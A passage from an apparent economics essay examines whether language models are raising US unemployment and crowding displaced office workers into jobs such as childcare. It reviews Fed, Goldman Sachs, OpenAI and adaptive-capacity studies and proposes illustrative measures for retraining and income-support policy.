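They attribute an increase of 0.8 percentage points in D to language models. This raises structural unemployment by 0.04 × 0.008 / (0.3 × 0.3 × 2.51), or 0.14 percentage points, if unemployment is 4%, the job-finding rate is 0.3 and the exponent is 0.7, the value they prefer. With the conventional exponent of 0.5, the increase is 0.09 points.

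For their other estimate, which doesn't use the index, they separated each group's job-loss and job-finding rates into a slow trend and a business-cycle component, then calculated the unemployment rate that the trends alone would produce. This natural rate rose by about 0.2 percentage points between the end of 2022 and May 2026. The high/high group contributed 0.12 points, and the high/low and low/low groups contributed 0.05 each.

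Ahn and Carollo stress that the uncertainty is considerable and describe the result as an upside risk to the natural rate, so the rise may be zero. The statistical margins are wide, and the method assumes that a business cycle lasts three years. If office hiring slumped for longer than that for ordinary reasons, the method would count the slump as part of the trend, and so of the natural rate. Ahn and Carollo also find that job-finding and tightness for the high/high group began to recover in the first half of 2026, which fits a long slump at least as well as lasting displacement.

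Still, even a rise of 0.2 points is small, about 340,000 people in today's labour force.

### Mismatch has fallen

*The U.S. labor market is healthier now than when ChatGPT launched* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs economists Elsie Peng and Ronnie Walker found in May 2026 that mismatch had fallen since 2022 and was slightly below its pre-pandemic level. Mismatch should be rising if language models are leaving workers stuck in the wrong occupations. Their index is the share of job seekers who would have to change occupation to equalise tightness across occupations, so it measures almost the same thing as Ahn and Carollo's formula.

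Both results can be true, because Ahn and Carollo estimate only AI's contribution and Goldman measures the total. Peng and Walker's explanation is that AI reduced openings in occupations that were short of workers in 2022, such as information clerks, secretaries and sales representatives. Suppose office work has 30 unemployed people and 50 vacancies, and all other work has 70 unemployed people and 50 vacancies. A fifth of job seekers would have to move to equalise tightness. If AI then removed 25 of the office vacancies, only about 3% would have to move. Mismatch would almost disappear, but no job seeker would have a better chance of finding work. By the matching function, hires would fall from 49 to 43, and an unemployed office worker's monthly chance of finding a job would fall from 65% to 46%.

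Peng and Walker warned that this was lucky timing, and that workers would probably have to adjust more in the next stage of AI. They estimated that openings were 12% lower, relative to an occupation's 2019 average, for each standard deviation of exposure to AI that replaces workers.

On the same day, the New York Fed published a different interpretation of the advertisements, *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026). It compares advertisements for more and less exposed occupations, using Anthropic's measure of what people do with Claude. Advertisements for exposed occupations fell relative to the rest, but the fall began before ChatGPT's release, did not speed up after it, and levelled off after 2023. Within exposed occupations, advertisements for junior and senior jobs moved together, which is hard to reconcile with the payroll evidence on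 young workers.

Lichtenberg attributes the disagreement to Goldman separating AI that replaces workers from AI that assists them. The baseline probably matters too, because a comparison with 2019 includes any decline before November 2022. Part of Goldman's 12% may therefore be unrelated to language models. The New York Fed's measure assigns 40% of workers an exposure of exactly zero, though some of them may do work that AI affects.

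Irwin reports that openings rose in October by 162,000 in finance and insurance and by 108,000 in professional and business services, two sectors often thought vulnerable to AI. One month is weak evidence, particularly in finance, where openings had fallen by 42,000 in September. Hiring can also fall while openings rise. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026), finance and insurance had 289,000 openings in September 2026, up from 257,000 a year earlier, but hires fell from 152,000 to 104,000. Employers may be struggling to find people with the right skills, or they may be in no hurry to fill the jobs.

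### Weak hiring without AI

Hiring has also slowed for workers less exposed to AI, and the slowdown has several plausible causes. Chen, Kudlyak and Mikhlin (2026) found in a San Francisco Fed note, *Job-Finding Anomalies of the Current Expansion*, that an unemployed person's monthly chance of finding a job fell from 30% in January 2023 to 25% three years later. It fell by 30% in relative terms for unemployed graduates but rose for people who had not finished high school. In the recession of 2007–09, it fell at every level of education.

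We would expect this pattern if AI were reducing demand for graduates, but also if technology firms were shrinking after hiring too many people, companies were removing layers of management, or government contracts were being cut. Chen and colleagues list all of these causes beside AI. Departures from the federal government may also have contributed. In September 2025, 137,000 people left federal jobs, compared with 31,000 in September 2026. Many of those who left were presumably graduates looking for office work, and language models had not displaced them.

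The Dallas Fed's analysis gives layoffs a larger role than Ahn and Carollo do. In *Climbing the employment ladder tough when bottom rung is broken*, Cheremukhin and Rincker attribute about half of the rise in unemployment between December 2023 (3.7%) and November 2025 (4.5%) to weaker hiring and half to more layoffs. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, since layoffs that rise in every group raise total unemployment without opening a gap between the groups. Cheremukhin and Rincker also found that changes in the labour force had almost no effect over that period. In the year since, a shrinking labour force accounts for the whole fall in unemployment.

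They also found that people with jobs were switching employers more often again in 2025, while unemployed people were not benefiting. Normally each switch leaves a vacancy behind, someone fills that and leaves another, and at the end of the chain an employer hires an unemployed person. Cheremukhin and Rincker estimate that this link has become weak, slow or broken. They offer three explanations:

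- New vacancies, perhaps because of AI, require skills that unemployed people lack.
- Firms that hired too many people in 2022 don't replace those who leave.
- Nervous employers prefer candidates who already have a job.

Only the skills explanation involves AI. The other two can produce the same weak hiring, and the preference for employed candidates would make things worse for both displaced workers and childcare applicants. Firms' accounts so far suggest that AI has not displaced workers on a large scale. A later post from Liberty Street Economics (2026) reports that layoffs because of AI remain uncommon, that some firms have cut hiring while others have added staff, and that most adjust by retraining workers.

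### What an indirect loss would look like

Falling job-finding rates among software developers are at most evidence of direct harm. Indirect losses would appear as falling tightness and job-finding rates in occupations that AI does not directly affect but that displaced workers enter. Both measures should fall further there than in unexposed occupations that displaced workers rarely enter, since a general slowdown would lower them in both groups.

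Nobody has found that pattern yet, though Ahn and Carollo's tightness measure could have picked up part of it. In the earlier example, 100 displaced typists join 120 applicants for 100 childcare and roofing jobs, and tightness in those two occupations together falls from 0.83 to 0.45. The measure would record this fall because it counts job seekers in the occupation where they end up working. In the actual data, tightness for less exposed workers has largely recovered. Ahn and Carollo got essentially the same tightness when they counted unemployed people by their previous occupation, which suggests that few people are moving from exposed to unexposed work, or that similar numbers are moving in each direction.

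The measure would be much less informative about which occupation was crowded. Childcare and roofing each made 50 hires, so it would split the 220 job seekers evenly and give both a tightness of 0.45. The true figures were 0.33 for childcare and 0.71 for roofing.

Averages over large groups can also hide problems in particular occupations. The low/low group has roughly 4 million unemployed people. If 200,000 displaced workers all looked for work in occupations within that group that together already had 200,000 unemployed people, the job-finding rate in those occupations would fall from 28.5% to about 20%, but the average for the whole group would barely change.

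Industry figures allow a cruder check, because employers should make more hires per opening where more people compete for each one. In health care and social assistance, which includes childcare, hires per opening fell from 0.57 in September 2025 to 0.48 in September 2026. Crowding would have raised the ratio, but hospitals dominate the sector, so the fall may not reflect childcare. In hotels and restaurants, openings fell by a third over the same year while hires rose, so hires per opening went from 0.77 to 1.33. A busy month with high turnover explains this rise better than an influx of job seekers. The number of people quitting hotel and restaurant jobs jumped by 197,000 in September 2026, and workers who expect to struggle to find another job don't usually quit.

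The people most likely to suffer indirect losses are hard to see in vacancy and unemployment data. Chen and colleagues estimate that, since January 2023, the likelihood of moving from outside the labour force into work has fallen by 20% for people aged 16 to 24 and by 23% for people with only a high school diploma. This matters because people outside the labour force make up about two-thirds of everyone who moves into work from not working. The fall could be due to crowding out or, as Chen and colleagues suggest, to a return to normal after the exceptional demand of 2022.

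Ahn and Carollo leave those people out of their main figures, along with unemployed people who have no previous occupation on record. When they assign estimated scores to the unemployed people, most of whom are looking for a first job, the rise in unemployment in the least exposed group goes from 0.4 points to 0.9.

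## Measures that combine exposure with the ability to move

Vacancy and unemployment figures can show crowding only once it has begun. A government that wants to act earlier needs a forecast, and most forecasts start from an exposure score. Whether the score is good enough depends on which of four purposes people use it for, because these need different amounts of information about where workers go.

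| Purpose | Needs data on job moves? | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Describing what AI can do | No | The technology, the year and the weight on software-dependent tasks |
| Forecasting which jobs employers will cut | Very little | Costs, adoption, rules that require a person, customers' response to lower prices |
| Finding which workers will be hurt | Yes, both out of exposed jobs and into others | Openings, rival applicants, workers' savings |
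| Estimating total unemployment | Yes | Total demand for labour |

Moves between occupations change total unemployment only when some openings stay empty. In the Oxford simulation, restricted movement more than doubled the rise in unemployment, but a wrong guess about the total number of jobs could easily matter more.

An exposure score alone is least useful for finding the workers who will be hurt. In *Workers’ exposure to AI* (2026), a brief from the UN's International Labour Organization (ILO), Rossana Merola and colleagues advise governments to treat scores as early warnings that work may change, not as forecasts of job loss, and to read them alongside data on employment, wages and job changes.

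### The adaptive capacity index

Sam Manning, who helped to build the 2023 exposure score, and Tomás Aguirre published an index in January 2026 that adds information about the workers themselves. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* covers 356 occupations, which employ 95.9% of the US workforce. The index has four components:

- Net liquid wealth: what the typical worker in the occupation owns, leaving out homes, businesses and vehicles and subtracting unsecured debt.
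- Skill transferability: how similar the occupation's skills and activities are to those of other occupations, with more weight on large and growing ones.
- Geographic density: how many jobs there are per square mile in the places where these workers live.
- Age: the share of workers aged 55 or over, which lowers the score.

Manning and Aguirre put the components on a common scale, average them with equal weights and convert the average into a rank between 0 and 1. An occupation at 0.75 has higher capacity than the occupations of 75% of US workers. They chose equal weights because they took no view on which component matters most.

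Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-median capacity to adapt to losing a job, and 6.1 million are in the bottom quarter for capacity. If exposure and capacity were unrelated, we would expect about 18.6 million and 9.3 million. Highly exposed workers are therefore better placed on average to cope with losing a job, and exposure alone is a poor guide to who would suffer most. Web designers have an exposure of 68% and the highest possible capacity, while the 1.7 million general secretaries and administrative assistants have a lower exposure, 59%, but a capacity of only 0.14. Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring US workers’ capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* that about 86% of the 6.1 million highly exposed, low-capacity workers are women.

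The study counts 6.1 million highly exposed workers with low capacity, but another version, which covers 300 occupations, finds only 3.3 million. The share of exposed workers with above-median capacity is almost the same, at 69% instead of 71%, so the general pattern is much safer to quote than the 6.1 million.

The index measures how well people could cope with losing a job more than which jobs they could move to. Of its four components, wealth correlates most strongly with exposure, at 0.59, compared with 0.23 for skill transferability. Savings help people pay their bills during a long job search, but Manning and Aguirre acknowledge there is little evidence that savings lead to better-paid jobs.

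Skill transferability is the index's only component about moving between occupations, and it leaves out most of what determines whether a move succeeds. It compares each occupation with every other one and gives more weight to those expected to grow, but an occupation that the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects to grow by 10% over a decade counts only 22% more than one of the same size that it expects to shrink by 10%. The formula does not include licences, rival applicants or the destination's exposure to AI. A payroll clerk whose skills suit a dozen other office jobs would get the same score even if AI were about to remove all of them. Manning and colleagues say that the index is probably most informative when displacement is isolated and related occupations stay stable.

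For indirect job losses, the larger gap is that the index covers displaced workers but not the people they compete with for jobs. An occupation counts as vulnerable only if it is in the top quarter for exposure, so childcare workers cannot qualify, however little they have saved. Manning and Aguirre note that an influx of clerical workers into child care could change how vulnerable both occupations are.

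### OpenAI's categories

*The AI jobs transition framework* (Richmond, 2026), published by OpenAI in April 2026, deals mainly with forecasting which jobs employers will cut. It sorts 921 occupations by whether AI can do much of the work, whether a person must remain involved, and whether lower prices would lead customers to buy enough more to maintain employment.

| Category | Share of US jobs | Conditions |
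|---|---|---|
| Higher automation risk | 18% | High exposure, weak need for a person, too little extra demand |
| Will reorganise | 24% | High exposure, strong need for a person, too little extra demand |
| Could grow with AI | 12% | High exposure, strong extra demand |
| Less immediate change | 46% | No clear near-term pressure |

The extra questions correct some misreadings of exposure scores. Court reporters, for example, have one of the highest scores, but most US jurisdictions require a person to certify each transcript. The demand question matters because customers may buy so much more at a lower price that employers still need as many people, as in the models where exposure raises pay.

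However, Richmond had GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, read occupation descriptions and estimate the need for a person and the response of demand, rather than measuring either. Richmond describes the demand figures as rough approximations. It is also unsettled how individual jobs should be classified. Axios' *New AI jobs risk paper posits less doom and gloom* (2026) gives software developers as an example of jobs that could grow, while OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) lists them among those likely to reorganise.

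OpenAI also has an interest in the answer because it sells the technology and would benefit from a finding that exposure overstates the danger to jobs. The company did publish the 18% figure, and Richmond warns that the categories are not forecasts of job loss, but OpenAI's supporting evidence deserves a closer look than a neutral source's would.

Richmond checks the framework against use of ChatGPT by estimating the share of each job's working time spent on exposed tasks for which people already use it. A task counts in full only if its share of ChatGPT use is at least as large as its share of work across the economy. The estimate is 23.8% for the higher-risk jobs, 3.7 times the 6.4% for those with less immediate change. But the exposure scores of the two groups, 90.0% and 27.4%, already differ by a factor of 3.3. Jobs that could grow have almost the same estimate as the higher-risk ones,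 at 22.7%. So the usage data mostly confirm that people use AI where it can help, as expected from the exposure scores, and do little to support the two new questions.

Unemployment doesn't separate the three exposed categories either. Between early 2024 and early 2026 the rate rose by 0.3 percentage points in each of them, including the one that could grow, and by 0.6 points in the jobs with less immediate change. It is still early, and the rises could have different causes in each group.

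OpenAI recommends closely monitoring higher-risk jobs whose workers have "limited pathways into adjacent roles", but the framework does not measure those pathways. Richmond acknowledges that the framework does not fully capture spillovers between occupations.

One of its estimates is still useful for studying them. GPT-5.4 estimated that a 10% cut in the price of childcare would raise demand by 7%, a response of 0.7. The earlier pay example assumed a response of 1.34, and pay fell by about 6% when 90 typists joined 1,000 childcare workers. With a response of 0.7, pay would have to fall by about 12% if it is the centres' only cost.

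### Two simple measures

The following measures are illustrations, built with invented numbers to show what information is missing. Nobody has tested them as forecasts.

Outgoing risk is the average exposure of the occupations that people leaving a job are likely to enter. If P_ij is the share of people leaving occupation *i* who go to *j*, and E_j is the exposure score of *j*, then

outgoing risk of *i* = Σ P_ij × E_j

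Two clerical occupations can have the same exposure score of 0.8 but different outgoing risk, which is the average score of the jobs that leavers move to. If 70% of leavers from the first occupation go to jobs scored 0.6 and 30% to jobs scored 0.1, its outgoing risk is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.45. If the shares for the second are 20% and 80%, its outgoing risk is 0.20. Workers who leave the first occupation are more likely to end up in another job with high exposure to AI.

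A low outgoing risk does not mean that those jobs have openings. *Graph-Based Analysis of AI-Driven Labor Market Transitions* (2026), which combines automation risk with shared skills for Egyptian jobs, has the same problem. It finds that only 24.4% of high-risk workers have a realistic route to a low-risk job without substantial retraining, and that taking such a route would lower their risk by an average of 48 percentage points. It identifies these routes by shared skills and does not limit how many people can take the same one.

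Incoming pressure measures the effect on the occupation that displaced workers enter. If employers displace D_i workers from occupation *i*, a share q_ij of them apply to *j*, and *j* has V_j vacancies, then

incoming pressure on *j* = Σ (D_i × q_ij) / V_j

If 30% of 1,000 displaced clerks apply to an occupation with 600 vacancies, they add 300 applicants, or 0.5 per vacancy. The harm depends on how many people were already applying. The table uses the hiring formula from the Oxford simulation.

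| Applicants already there | Their chance of a job before | After the clerks apply | Indirect job losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 88% | 70% | 27 |
| 600 | 63% | 52% | 69 |
| 1,800 | 32% | 28% | 71 |

Incoming pressure is 0.5 in every row. Where vacancies are plentiful, only about 13% of the jobs that clerks get would otherwise have gone to someone already applying. In the most crowded row, 86% would have, but the losses are spread over so many applicants that each one's chance falls by only four percentage points. Incoming pressure should therefore be reported with a third number, the existing applicants per vacancy.

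Results also depend on how the map of links between occupations is built. Merola and colleagues link occupations by shared activities and conclude that manual, care and craft occupations are at the edge of the network and experience fewer spillovers. The Oxford simulation, which uses recorded job changes, finds the opposite for childcare workers. Records of moves or applications are better for measuring incoming pressure, because a map of shared activities tends to miss easy-entry jobs such as childcare.

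### What the extra information costs

The shares in both formulas, like the links in the simulated networks, come from past data, and a large AI shock could change them. Many clerks who left in ordinary years probably chose their new occupation, but a clerk who has been out of work for six months may apply much more widely.

Job-move data are also sparse for small occupations. Suppose a survey records 40 people leaving an occupation and 12 of them, or 30%, entering a particular job. The true share could plausibly be between 16% and 44%, which would put the pressure in the example between about 0.26 and 0.74. The adaptive capacity index has a similar weakness. Manning and Aguirre accept an occupation's wealth figure if at least 15 people in it answered the survey, and they had to estimate skill data for about 15% of occupations.

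Errors in the exposure score also carry over. Random errors partly cancel in an average over many destinations, but the effect of a choice that changes every score does not. Suppose the destinations scored 0.6 have 20% of their tasks directly exposed and 80% dependent on added software, and the ones scored 0.1 have 20% dependent on software and none directly exposed. The outgoing risk of 0.45 gives software-dependent tasks the usual half weight. It would be 0.14 with no weight on them and 0.76 with full weight. The second occupation's risk would be 0.04 with no weight and 0.36 with full weight. The two occupations keep the same ranking here, but the level of risk means very little by itself. Scores that change with the AI model doing the rating would add a further error.

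An exposure score can't measure incoming pressure on its own, because it doesn't give the number of displaced workers. If employers displace 2,000 clerks instead of 1,000, the pressure doubles.

### The case for keeping simple scores

These drawbacks are a reasonable argument for leaving exposure scores alone. Other researchers can check and repeat a score that applies one test to published task descriptions. Each added ingredient gives the score's maker another choice, and the maker may prefer a particular answer. The adaptive capacity count nearly halves between versions, and OpenAI's account places software developers in a different category from the one Axios reported. Data on moves between occupations would only add error to a description of what AI can do.

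The objection to keeping only the score is that policymakers will also use it to decide whom to help, and it directs their attention towards people who are on average better able to cope. Changing the raters does not fix this. In the index by Mouchel and colleagues, 0.5% of workers in the lowest-paid fifth are in occupations above the usual threshold of 0.5, down from 4.7% under the 2023 labels. In the highest-paid fifth, the share is 38.4%, up from 34.2%. Mouchel and colleagues warn that a programme aimed at exposed workers would therefore spend more on higher-paid ones.

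The better compromise is to publish the exposure score unchanged, with the other measures beside it. Readers could then see that an occupation has low exposure but high pressure from workers moving in from other occupations, which a single index would hide by averaging the two. They could also disregard the second figure where the data are poor.

### Directing retraining and income support

Retraining programmes have to choose whom to train and for which jobs. Selecting people with high exposure and low capacity is sensible, and Manning and colleagues suggest that governments consider using such measures to set eligibility for transition programmes. Choosing by region would work less well. The share of workers in high-exposure, low-capacity jobs lies between 3.1% and 5.2% in 90% of US metropolitan and smaller urban areas, so a scheme confined to the areas with the highest shares would miss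 most of these workers.

A low exposure score is a bad criterion for choosing which occupation to retrain workers for, because it doesn't show how crowded the occupation already is. Training agencies should look first for occupations where openings stay unfilled, which also matters for the retraining routes in the Oxford group's simulation. Richmond recommends reskilling for the higher-risk jobs, but only better measurement and monitoring for jobs with less immediate change. These include home-health aides and probably childcare workers, who could face more competition because of the reskilling.

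The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, argues in *We must diversify our workforce bets* for trying several approaches to retraining instead of relying on one. That seems wise given how uncertain the measures are. GovAI's policy brief *Addressing the U.S. Labor Market Impacts of Advanced AI* recommends better tracking of job transitions, which would supply the data that both illustrative measures lack.

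A harder question for income support is whether workers should have to show that AI caused their job loss. The United States has often tied help to a cause. Its Trade Adjustment Assistance programme helped workers who lost jobs to foreign trade, and Equitable Growth (2026) describes earlier and later schemes for farmers in the Great Depression and for coal miners and loggers affected by environmental rules. The same GovAI brief suggests exploring a scheme for automation. Brookings' *Workforce policy for the age of AI* also favours targeted, adaptive policy over sweeping intervention.

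A cause test cannot work for indirect losses. In the typist example, about 40 of the 60 original childcare applicants failed to get a job. Thirty of them would have got one if the typists had not applied, and 10 would have failed anyway. Neither officials nor the applicants could tell which were which. An exposure test would do worse because it would reject all 40.

That supports the position in The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* that governments should strengthen general support such as unemployment insurance instead of designing AI-specific schemes. The article recommends this because nobody knows yet which jobs AI will affect. Indirect losses are another reason for general support, and it would hold even if we did know.

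General support also has gaps. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* notes that many eligible Americans never claim because the rules confuse them or the application is too complicated, and questions how much the benefits pay and how long they last. US unemployment insurance also generally requires recent earnings, so a school leaver who loses a first job offer to an experienced office worker would get nothing.
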